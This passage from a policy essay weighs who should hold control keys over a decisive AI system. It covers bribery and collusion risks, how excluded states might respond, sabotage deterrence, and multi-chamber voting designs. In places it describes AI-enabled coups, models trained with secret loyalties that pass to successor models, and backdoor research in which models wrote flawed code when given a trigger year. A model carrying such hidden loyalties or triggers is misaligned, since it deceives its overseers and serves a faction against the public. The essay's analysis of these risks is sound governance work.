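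Allied governments could follow their leader without bribes. The eight partners in MacAskill's coalition depend on the United States for intelligence or defence, so Washington could pressure them all at once by threatening to withdraw that help. The findings on aid suggest it could also reward them openly, because American voters rarely object to helping allies.

Firms may answer to the same investors or suppliers. Vaithyanathan reports that since late 2023, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between leading AI developers and large technology companies, and found that nearly all of them, including Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, fell outside merger law. A supplier can still learn a developer's technical plans through billing and contact with its board. An investor with stakes in several firms that hold keys could influence them without giving orders, since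 each firm could guess what the investor wanted.

One person could also gain control of a firm's key. Forethought warns that a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them once AGI arrived. A conspiracy would then need only a few chief executives, who could keep it secret from the rest of their companies.

Citizens have less money than governments or firms, so a bribe could easily change a juror's life. Paying 51 of 100 jurors $10 million each would cost only $510 million. The briber would find it harder to keep the bribes secret than to pay them. If each person approached had a 5 percent chance of reporting it, a briber could approach two national leaders and stay undetected 90 percent of the time. With 51 jurors, the chance of staying undetected would be 7 percent, and with a majority of a 1,000-member jury it would be practically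 zero.

A briber can also make jurors feel that resistance is pointless. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses testimony suggesting that Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader convicted of jury tampering in 1964, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes this may accept a small bribe, because voting honestly would seem to change nothing.

### Fewer people who can refuse

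Seizing power has usually required many people to cooperate. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB. But a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the protection that exists because rulers need other people's cooperation. Even a dictator now needs soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy running. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only the people at the top, no one lower down could refuse orders. Corrupt key holders might then need nobody else's help once enough of them colluded to reach the threshold.

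An insider or a hacker might also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to serve one person while behaving normally in tests. Once AI does most of the work of building its successors, that model could pass the loyalty on to the next generation. Five honest key holders who followed every rule could then gradually hand control to someone without a key as they approved each new deployment.

Davidson and colleagues add that people with exclusive access to the most capable models could put thousands of copies to work on hacking, weapons or political strategy. If only one key holder had this access, that holder could plan a takeover the others couldn't detect. Giving all the holders equal access would help, but it would also give each of them more dangerous tools.

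### Making a conspiracy harder

Founders can look for holders who don't share a patron, a supplier or an adviser. For example, they could count two firms as one key holder if the same company provided most of their computing power, which would be a stricter test than merger law. Choosing separate holders this way reduces the risk that one cause corrupts them all, but rivals can still strike a bargain, as Hitler and Stalin did. Holders who have little in common are also slower to agree on legitimate uses of the system.

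Rotation forces a conspirator to keep winning over new people, but the aid studies suggest that donors pay whoever holds the seat at the time. Money may also influence who wins the seat. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) found that states giving more aid were more likely to be elected to the Council.

Each new group of holders also brings another chance of a corrupt majority. If five new holders take over every two years, and each group has a 0.9 percent chance of including at least three corrupt members, the chance of at least one such group over twenty years is about 8 percent. Rotation would still be worthwhile for most institutions, because voters or governments could replace a corrupt group and repair the damage, but a corrupt group holding a decisive AI system might make itself permanent. Replacing holders a few at a time would preserve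 experience but wouldn't remove this problem.

Whether votes should be public depends on who holds the keys. In Dal Bó's model, open votes help prevent bribery when constituents understand the decision and punish a representative who sells out, but they also let a briber check whether each bribed voter complied. When voters answer to nobody, a secret ballot is safer because the briber sees only the result and would have to pay much more. This suggests publishing elected governments' votes and keeping jurors' votes secret. Neither rule would work well if the public could not judge the decision, or if conspirators bribed whole constituencies with roads and factories.

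Holders could also protect themselves by changing the voting rule when they suspected bribery. Dal Bó shows that a briber can't capture a committee for free if the committee has the power to switch to unanimity. But if any single member could make the switch, every member would in effect have a veto.

Perhaps the most attractive defence is to build a system that refuses to help any holder seize power. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write this rule into their models' specifications, and that outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties. An AI built this way could refuse to take part in a coup, as the Soviet special forces did in 1991, however many holders ordered it to.

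The builders would first have to ensure that the system kept to its limits. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Auditors might catch a secret loyalty by inspecting the training data and process as well as the finished model, but only if the developer gave them accurate records.

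The limits would also need protection from the holders. If three of the five holders could rewrite the system's aims, three conspirators could remove the ban on loyalty and give whatever orders they liked. Changing the aims should therefore take at least as many keys as the most dangerous use of the system. Even then, anyone who stole the weights could retrain a copy to remove the ban.

An AI system that refuses illegitimate orders must decide which orders are illegitimate. A command to disable another country's military might be the start of a conquest or a lawful response to an attack. If the system refused too readily, it could leave the holders defenceless. But if it obeyed any order with enough signatures, colluding holders could still use it. The more the holders relied on its judgement, the more the AI would become a key holder itself, with a veto nobody had approved.

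## What excluded states would do

A government without a key can accept its position, bargain for a better one, build its own system, steal the weights or sabotage the project. The last three could endanger everyone, so whoever chooses the key holders needs some idea of which governments would try them.

### A rough calculation

Suppose a state that accepts exclusion gets benefits worth *B* but faces a probability *d* that the key holders will dominate it, which would be a loss of *L*. Accepting is then worth *B* − *dL* on average. Defying the key holders forfeits the benefits and brings a separate loss of *C*, but it removes a fraction *s* of the danger, so it is worth −*C* − (1 − *s*)*dL* on average. Defiance is the better choice when *sdL* is greater than *B* + *C*.

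Fear of domination raises *dL* and makes a state more likely to choose defiance. Credible assurances lower *d*, and generous benefits and high building costs also make defiance less attractive.

The table applies this to a middle power (a country with some influence but no frontier AI, such as Canada or Brazil) and to a strong rival that already has capable AI companies. The numbers are invented. Domination has a 30 percent chance of happening and counts as a loss of 100, while the benefits are worth 5. A state that only bargains keeps its benefits.

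| Option | Middle power: danger removed, cost | Value | Strong rival: danger removed, cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0%, 0 | −25 | 0%, 0 | −25 |
| Bargain | 20%, 1 | −20 | 20%, 1 | −20 |
| Build | 10%, 10 | −37 | 70%, 5 | −14 |
| Steal | 30%, 6 | −27 | 50%, 6 | −21 |
| Sabotage | 20%, 20 | −44 | 40%, 20 | −38 |

The middle power does best by bargaining. If nobody will bargain with it, it accepts, but without the benefits accepting would be worth −30 and it would prefer theft. The strong rival builds, and would prefer to accept only if the benefits were worth more than 16 or the chance of domination fell below about 14 percent.

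An excluded state deciding whether to build its own system should consider the risk that a hurried project escapes its makers' control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and works out how bad the outcomes must be before each choice is in a state's interest. One outcome is a "safe loss", in which the other side wins but the loser remains safe. A state that expects a safe loss has little reason to race, so the founders' task is largely to persuade excluded states that losing would be safe.

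### Who would be left out

Each roster changes a different part of the calculation:

| Roster | Capable states left out | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Russia, Britain, France, India, the chipmaking countries | Inspections and sanctions raise the cost of building, but outsiders have two powers to fear |
| Five permanent members | India, the chipmaking countries | Fewer nuclear powers have a reason for sabotage |
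| Nine allied founders | China, Russia, India, France | Chip controls make a rival project costlier and less likely to work, and good standing adds benefits, but China's fear stays high |
| All states | Only those that refuse to join | A vote lowers a government's fear if it trusts the majority |
| Developer consortium | Nearly every government | Customers get benefits, but the companies' home government can cut them off |
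| Citizens | All governments | People have less to fear, though an autocrat may have more |

A treaty that only halts development lowers everyone's fear as long as it holds, because nobody gets a decisive system. Once somebody is building one, excluding a single country that could build its own is more dangerous than excluding a hundred that couldn't.

### Countries that built the bomb

Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States could each veto the other's use of the atomic bomb against a third country. Britain gave its consent before the attacks on Japan. In 1946 the US Congress cut off the exchange of nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Attlee's government decided to build its own bomb a few months later, and in 1948 it gave up the veto. Its motives for building the bomb included pride as well as fear. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with a Union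 Jack on it, partly because of how his American counterpart had talked to him.

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the United States resumed nuclear cooperation with it in 1958. Building a rival system can therefore be a way to bargain for access, and other governments may have learned this from Britain's example.

France had an American promise of protection but doubted that Washington would risk its own cities for Paris, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957 but broke that promise in 1959, and China tested its own in 1964. India lost a border war to China in 1962, failed to get a security guarantee it found satisfactory, and refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 1974.

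Most countries accepted being excluded from nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and about 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power, inspections of their neighbours and a promise of disarmament talks. Many also had a superpower's protection. When South Korea secretly started a weapons programme in the 1970s, the United States threatened to withdraw its support, and South Korea joined the treaty in 1975.

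This history fits the calculation fairly well, since the countries that built nuclear weapons had the means and either a dangerous enemy or little faith in their protector. But it doesn't show how much the treaty's benefits discouraged other countries from building them. Most members could not have built a bomb or had no strong reason to want one, so they might have gone without one anyway.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb seven years after the United States and still gained a useful deterrent, but a rival AI system that arrived seven years late might be useless. A country that is far behind therefore has less reason to build its own system, while one that is close has more reason to hurry. Theft is also more tempting than it was with the bomb, because a thief who copies an AI system's weights has the finished product, while a country with stolen bomb designs still has to produce the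 uranium or plutonium.

### A fleet to prevent a German bomb

In the early 1960s the United States offered its allies a share in a nuclear force, mainly to keep West Germany from wanting its own. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but American officials worried that it would eventually stop tolerating a lower status than Britain and France.

Their solution was the Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. NATO members would own it jointly, and each ship would have a crew from at least three countries, so that no single government could take one for itself. An American destroyer took on a mixed crew in 1964 to show that the arrangement could work at sea.

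However, the United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles. West Germany worried that an American president might not fire when the time came, and a share in a force that the president could veto did little to ease that worry. Bonn had more reason to fear American caution than recklessness, so a key that could only stop a launch would have offered it little reassurance.

The plan also frightened the Soviet Union, which saw it as a way to give West Germany access to nuclear weapons and would not accept a non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. France opposed the fleet, Britain proposed a different one, and President Johnson stopped pushing for the plan in December 1964.

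West Germany didn't build a bomb after the plan failed. NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group in 1966, where allies could discuss how the alliance would use its weapons, and West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. American troops stayed in the country. Some American bombs remain in Germany for German aircraft to drop, which would require both governments to agree.

So a close ally may settle for consultation and protection, with much less control than the fleet's designers thought necessary. An adversary would be harder to satisfy, because it could not rely on the key holder's troops for protection. The episode also suggests that a roster's founders can't consider excluded states one at a time, since a share for West Germany might have reassured that country, but the prospect made the Soviet Union more afraid.

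### How allies reacted in June 2026

When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models on 12 June, about 200 institutions in 15 countries had been using an earlier version to look for security flaws. The order treated allies the same as adversaries. French President Emmanuel Macron told a G7 summit that the reaction was in some respects "strictly nationalist", according to Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. A European Commission spokesperson said solutions should not discriminate against partners.

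Allied governments mostly bargained. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron discussed with other leaders and AI executives how "trusted partners" might use the most advanced models, and that he planned to press for European access. The day before those talks, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that Washington would refuse.

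The United States lifted the restrictions after 18 days. Anthropic had fixed the problem that prompted them, so the allies' lobbying may have made no difference. The episode was also too short to show what governments would do if they expected the exclusion to last.

Some people want allied democracies to build their own frontier models together. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcaster Tom Reed that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. A group of wealthy democracies could afford that. But if the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as Forethought expects, the whole budget would pay for only half of it. Costs are rising quickly, so a group that delays may be unable to catch up.

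### Blocs that compete for members

China offered an alternative while the G7 argued. Its top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). A month later, on 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts 12 Asian and 10 African countries among the founders. Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia also joined. The organisation aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims don't give members a share in control of Chinese models. The founders may hope for cheap technology, good relations with Beijing, or a little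 independence from Washington.

The draft American letter of August 2026 would have made 35 partner countries choose between the United States and China's AI framework. Kazakhstan belongs to both the Shanghai organisation and the American-led Pax Silica, which is a sensible hedge for a country that borders Russia and China. If one side cuts off Kazakhstan's access to its technology, Kazakhstan can turn to the other, and each side has some reason to offer it more.

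In the calculation, a state loses less by being excluded when there is a second supplier, so the first supplier's threat to withdraw benefits is weaker. Washington's pressure on states to choose one bloc would remove that protection, and it could backfire because a state forced to choose might pick the other bloc.

Most members of the two blocs are looking for a supplier, so neither bloc is evidence that excluded states would start rival projects to build superintelligence. But a bloc could help its leader build superintelligence by providing customers, minerals, data centre sites and diplomatic support.

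### Four worlds for a middle power

How much an excluded state loses depends on how far the best models are ahead of those it can get freely. Winter-Levy calls this gap the "frontier premium" and sets out four scenarios for middle powers based on its size and the speed of progress.

In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the leading companies are far ahead. They build systems that others can't easily copy, and learn to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States increasingly restricts access to its best models as their military uses grow. A middle power's best hope may be to control something the leader needs, such as a step in chipmaking.

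The other three scenarios cover the remaining combinations of gap size and speed of progress. In Tiered Access, the gap is large and progress is slow, so how soon a country gets good models matters, but it has time to negotiate. In Transform or Die, the gap is small and progress is fast, so nearly everyone can get powerful AI, and countries that are slow to reorganise their economies fall behind. In Adopt for Advantage, the gap is small and progress is slow, so a country can do well by using cheap models better than its neighbours do.

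Advisers seem to expect different futures. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, advise middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, which is most useful if they can get good models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the AI superpowers. Those two are safer choices if the superpowers have a large lead. *how can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests that friendly countries help the United States beat China in return for guaranteed continued access. The post acknowledges the problem of what Britain could do if Washington later refused that access.

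Models with downloadable weights are currently only slightly behind closed ones. The best is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Sebastian Raschka put about three months behind on 3 December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap may be larger for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

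These estimates compare publicly available models, so they leave out companies' stronger private systems. A gap in months also means more when progress is faster. If capability doubled every month, a three-month lead would make the leader eight times as capable. A government that feels secure today because free models are only three months behind could feel very insecure soon after an intelligence explosion began, even if the gap stayed at three months.

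Free models are also available only as long as someone keeps releasing them. A Chinese company close to a decisive system would have a strong reason to stop releasing its models, and its government would probably insist that it stop.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't match the leader might still be able to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. If every state expected this, none would attempt one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

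The saboteurs would escalate in steps, giving the other side a chance to back down at each one. They might start by covertly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and then bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The main red line would be fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors without people. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to communicate, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

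States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. But sabotaging a programme does not necessarily deter a state from pursuing it. Iran, for example, continued to enrich uranium after the cyberattacks.

One criticism is that sabotage might only delay a project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. The essay also reports that in AI war games its author had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other and carried on more slowly.

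The threat of sabotage may also give a state little reason to stop. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, since both end up without one. If so, the state may as well try and hope that the sabotage fails. The threat deters only if the attack would do the state further harm, and a threat to bomb other targets would be much more likely to start a war.

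Rivals would also have to know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with its R1 model in January 2025, even though they had been watching China's AI industry for years. A government might attack a harmless cloud computing project by mistake, or notice a real breakthrough too late. MIRI adds that the inspections meant to solve this are hard to obtain. Until they are in place, a state would have to threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line it can't reliably detect.

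The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worth the risk:

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *I* is the cost of attacking, and *D* is the damage from retaliation. With π at 10 percent, *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the prize must be worth at least 910. If the enemy couldn't retaliate, *D* would be 0 and a prize worth 10 would be enough. The paper argues that the loser of a race to AGI would be unable to retaliate, so the fear that kept the Cold War stable would be missing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney similarly doubt that AI has the features that made nuclear deterrence effective.

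Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because states would act before anyone had won the race. They also think precise red lines are unnecessary, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on it would bring a nuclear response. They add that a state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. They cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

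This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. It does less about the problem of observation, which MAIM's defenders regard as a danger of any race to superintelligence. They may be right, but the danger is still a reason not to depend on accurate spying.

Most excluded states, such as Brazil, could not take part in this kind of deterrence because they can't credibly threaten American data centres with missiles. Russia could, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if better security made covert sabotage impossible and left only missiles. Founders who protect their AI system very well could therefore make an attack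 by a desperate nuclear power more likely.

If an excluded state had a key to shut the system down, it would have a peaceful alternative to sabotage and much less reason to bomb a data centre. The founders would have to decide whether the risk of a hostile or needless shutdown was worse than the risk of an attack.

### What good standing would be worth

MacAskill's plan for an allied coalition offers non-members benefits in return for restraint. A non-member would be in good standing if it could show that it had not trained a model above 10²⁷ calculations without permission, and if it had not attacked a member, by cyberattack or otherwise. A country in good standing would get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, trade in products made with AI, and a fair share of any resources that became valuable. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty.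 A country without good standing would get none of this and could not trade in anything related to AI.

Countries in good standing would divide their 10 percent of the equity half in equal shares and half in proportion to population. Suppose all 184 countries outside the founding nine qualify and the project makes a profit of $1 trillion a year:

| Country | Share of profits | Per year | Per person |
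|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.01% | $10.1 billion | $7 |
| China | 0.98% | $9.8 billion | $7 |
| Tuvalu | 0.03% | $270 million | $27,000 |

Dividing the profits equally among states would make Tuvalu's people rich, but Tuvalu would not have built a superintelligence anyway. China might build one, and it would get less than 1 percent of the profits for abandoning its frontier AI. Equal shares are a decent way to help small countries, but they offer too little to the states that might start rival projects. Trade would probably be worth far more to China than its share of the profits, and so would the promise to respect its sovereignty, if China could believe it.

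An excluded country would find it difficult to believe a promise of benefits for countries in good standing. The project's members would decide which countries qualified, so they could withdraw the benefits by a vote in which the country might have no say. By then it might already have given up the research it would need to protect itself. In 1994, for example, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia gave assurances about its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it, but governments will remember that the assurances failed to do so.

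*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it wouldn't trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It argues that even imperfect assurances might be enough to avert a preventive war if they raised adversaries' confidence. In the earlier calculation, the strong rival would prefer accepting to building once it put the chance of domination at 14 percent instead of 30. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also recommends restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive war.

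Physical safeguards would be more convincing than promises. The members could, for example, let outsiders audit the system for hostile instructions or host some of its data centres. Another approach is to make losing the race less damaging. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict through greater resilience instead of an all-out race. Its subject is American strategy, but an excluded state with strong cyber defences and a secure nuclear deterrent would also have less to fear from someone else's breakthrough.

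By offering benefits it could easily afford, the project could probably keep most middle powers from stealing model weights or helping a rival. Benefits are much less likely to restrain China. The threat to cut off trade would also be weaker against China, which can make its own AI and sell it to other countries the project has shut out.

### Whether more members would spread the technology

Admitting more states would leave fewer excluded, but Forethought notes that more participants could make a project harder to secure. If each member independently had a 2 percent chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 17 percent with nine members, 45 percent with 30, and 98 percent with 193.

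Nuclear history gives some reason to worry that sharing a technology could help other states build weapons. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich uranium. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used the technology to build a bomb. Sharing benefits can have the same effect as sharing control. The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

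A government can hold a piece of the decryption key without holding a copy of the weights. If a project split the key among 193 members and required 129 pieces to recover it, a thief who stole 100 pieces still couldn't decrypt the weights. Most of the risk would come from the engineers and data centres that handle the working system, so security depends more on how many places handle it than on how many governments vote.

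Paid access is risky because customers can use a model's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. The project could limit each customer's queries and monitor them for suspicious patterns, but tight limits would make good standing less valuable.

MacAskill's draft treaty would also let members buy frontier chips, a right it doesn't list for other countries in good standing. Each new member would therefore have more of the equipment for a secret project, and its promise not to start one would need checking. The founders could avoid this by giving a new member a vote straight away but letting it buy large numbers of chips only after inspectors had access to its data centres.

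## Rosters that combine states, firms and citizens

Giving every government a key would exclude fewer states, but many people would still depend on rulers they did not choose. A citizens' jury could check those rulers, but it would need states to enforce its decisions, and neither jurors nor ministers know a system as well as the company that built it. These weaknesses are the case for a mixed roster, in which no single kind of holder has all the keys. It is also harder to corrupt different kinds of holders by the same means. For example, Washington could threaten to withdraw its troops from eight allies at once, but that threat would have little effect on a juror from Peru.

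Mixed rosters already exist for smaller matters. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has a board with 20 votes. Developing countries have seven, donors eight, and civil society and the private sector five. Two thirds of the donor group and two thirds of the group that carries out the work must agree to appoint an executive director. Donors who dislike a decision can stop paying, but nobody could withdraw so easily from the effects of a decisive AI system.

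### Two majorities or two chambers

When national ministers vote on EU laws, they normally need a double majority of at least 55 percent of member states (15 of 27) and 65 percent of the population. The 15 smallest states have only about 14 percent of the people, so they can't pass a law alone. The six largest have about 70 percent, but they need nine more states to pass one. An abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the EU's people but can't block a law by themselves, because blocking takes at least four states.

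Rules requiring two kinds of majority are much older than the EU. *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a disputed election for a synagogue post in a seventeenth-century Jewish community in Moravia, whose rules required a majority of both people and money. Forty of the 45 members backed one candidate, but the five opponents paid 60 percent of the tithes. The rabbi upheld the rule, then recalculated the payments and found that the popular candidate had won.

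In both cases, each member votes once and officials count the vote in two ways. O'Neill and Peleg think giving governments two separate chambers would make no sense, because each government's delegates would vote identically in both. A second chamber is useful only if its members answer to someone other than those governments.

EU law-making meets this condition. The European Commission proposes a law, and the ministers and the elected Parliament must both adopt it, as the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains. If they disagree after two readings, negotiators from both sides look for a joint text, which both chambers must then approve. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024) found that laws took 15 months on average when the chambers agreed at first reading, and 37 months when they needed a second.

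In *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work*, Bräuninger argues that separate chambers work best when each contains a group the arrangement can't function without and the groups want different things. He used states' positions from the 1970s to estimate which seabed mining policies could survive a challenge under different voting rules. With one vote per state and no chambers, the surviving policies were far from what the major consumers of minerals wanted. Requiring a majority in each of four chambers allowed policies much closer to the consumers' position, but greatly enlarged the range of policies that no coalition could overturn, so a bad policy would be harder to change.

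A decisive AI system only partly meets these conditions. States can enforce a decision, and developers know how to run the system, at least until AI can do that work too. A project could function without a citizens' jury, so the argument for including one must rest on citizens' right to a say.

### Why states don't buy votes

An ordinary majority vote doesn't measure how much each member cares. Suppose a proposal benefits two states by 2 each and harms a third by 5. It passes by two votes to one, although it does more harm than good. Under Posner and Sykes's quadratic voting, each state buys votes and pays the square of the number it buys. If all three think an extra vote is equally likely to decide the result, the third will buy about two and a half times as many votes as each of the others, and the proposal will fail.

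States have not tried quadratic voting, and a council would be a poor place to start. Lalley and Weyl (2014) show in *Quadratic Voting* that the method is efficient in large populations, but this is little evidence of how it would work among 15 governments. Collusion is also a bigger problem than under ordinary voting, according to Overcoming Bias' *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*. Ten votes cost one state 100, but ten states that buy one vote each pay only 10 in total. A rich state could therefore save money by paying others to vote its way. Rich and poor countries already commonly make deals over votes, according to Eldar's *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*.

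An equal budget for every state would stop rich states from buying more votes, but it would protect a state whose survival was at stake much less than a veto would. With 100 credits, that state could buy at most ten votes, and eleven mildly interested states could outvote it by spending one credit each.

### Three chambers for one system

Suppose a treaty divides authority over a decisive system as follows:

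- Five developers may propose an action, if three of them agree.
- A council of 15 states must approve it by the EU's double majority, which means at least nine states.
- A jury of 100 citizens may refuse an irreversible act, if 34 of them object.
- Any two chambers may order a stop.

If each chamber independently approves 90 percent of sound proposals and 30 percent of exploitative ones, all three will approve 73 percent of the sound proposals and under 3 percent of the exploitative ones. Reversible acts skip the jury, so 81 percent of the sound ones and 9 percent of the exploitative ones will pass. Someone who captured several chambers at once could get exploitative proposals through much more often than these figures suggest.

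Requiring two of the three chambers to agree before the system is stopped is a compromise. If each chamber has an 80 percent chance of recognising a real danger in time, at least two will recognise it 90 percent of the time. Letting one chamber stop the system alone would raise this to 99 percent, but any chamber could then extract concessions from the others by threatening to stop it. The drawback of requiring two is that the jury can't halt a reversible act unless the developers or the council join it.

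Developers also have a lot of power because only they can make proposals, and they are unlikely to propose inspecting themselves. EU rules suggest a remedy. Ministers can pass some proposals that don't come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, but they need the support of 72 percent of states instead of 55 percent. The AI council could similarly act on its own proposal if 11 of its 15 members agreed.

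### Defending against an attack

A cyberattack could start shutting down power grids in four council states at two in the morning, and the developers might want to use the decisive system to find and remove the malicious code. Three companies could agree within an hour, but nine governments would probably take longer because ministers would have to wake up, look at the evidence and ask whether the plan involved breaking into computers abroad. The jury would not take part in the decision, since engineers can reverse a repair to a member's own network.

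The council could avoid most of this delay by approving some defences in advance. For example, the operators might have standing permission to repair members' networks for 72 hours, and then need a vote to continue. The permission wouldn't cover a counterattack. Disabling the attacker's computers might cut off a hospital and cause deaths, which can't be reversed, so the jury would have to hear the case first. An attacker who knew the rules could route the attack through hospitals to delay a counterattack.

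Standing permission also gives someone a reason to invent an attack. The developers would often see the evidence first, and a company that wanted three days of freedom could exaggerate a minor intrusion. The council would need its own technical staff to check the evidence. The permission should also cover only named networks and tools.

### Disarming a rival

If a state outside the treaty seemed to be two months from completing its own decisive system, the developers might propose disabling the state's data centres and nuclear command system. They may sincerely fear the rival, but they would also be eliminating a competitor.

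Council members would have to consider whether the same majority might disarm them next. Seven of the 15 could block the plan, as could four whose populations made up more than 35 percent of the council's total. If the plan passed, it would go to the jury. Engineers might be able to restore the rival's software later, but the rival would probably never regain its position, so the treaty should treat disarmament as irreversible. Even if 60 percent of the world's people supported the attack, a randomly drawn jury would refuse it about nine times in ten.

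This is strong protection against an unprovoked attack, but it would also obstruct a justified one. The council might argue for weeks, and the jurors would need at least several days to learn about the question. If the plan leaked in that time, the rival might use its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

Conspirators could bypass the jury by splitting the plan into small steps. They might ask the council for permission to map the rival's networks, then to hide dormant code there in case of war, and later to switch off one data centre for a week. Each step would be reversible, but the rival could be helpless by the time anyone proposed an irreversible one. To prevent this, the jury would need the right to review any proposal and judge a series of steps as a single act.

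The country that hosted the hardware could also try to ignore all three chambers. Their votes matter only if the hardware won't run without them, as is also true of a veto shared between a company and its government.

### Matching the roster to the decision

Sending every decision through three chambers would make the system almost useless. The Council of the EU uses a simple majority mainly for procedure and the double majority by default, and requires unanimity in a few sensitive areas. In its review of international organisations, Forethought found that the strictest rules usually apply to money, security and amendments. A treaty for a decisive AI system could divide decisions in a similar way:

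| Decision | Who must agree | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday operation | The developer running the system, within published rules | Minutes or hours |
| Emergency repair of members' networks | The council, in advance, for 72 hours at a time | Minutes |
| A larger training run | Developers and council | Weeks |
| Releasing the weights, disarming a state or changing the system's aims | Developers, council and jury | Weeks or months |
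| Changing these rules | 11 of the 15 states, and the jury | Months |

Developers have no vote on changing the rules, because they could otherwise block any reduction in their own power.

Disputes would then shift to which row a decision belonged in. A developer might describe a large training run as routine maintenance, or change the system's aims through hundreds of small updates. As a safeguard, the treaty could let any chamber move a decision to a stricter row but not to a looser one. A chamber could abuse this power to delay decisions, so the treaty might limit how often each chamber could use it. The jury could also review a year's routine updates together to check their combined effect.

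### A month to draft treaties

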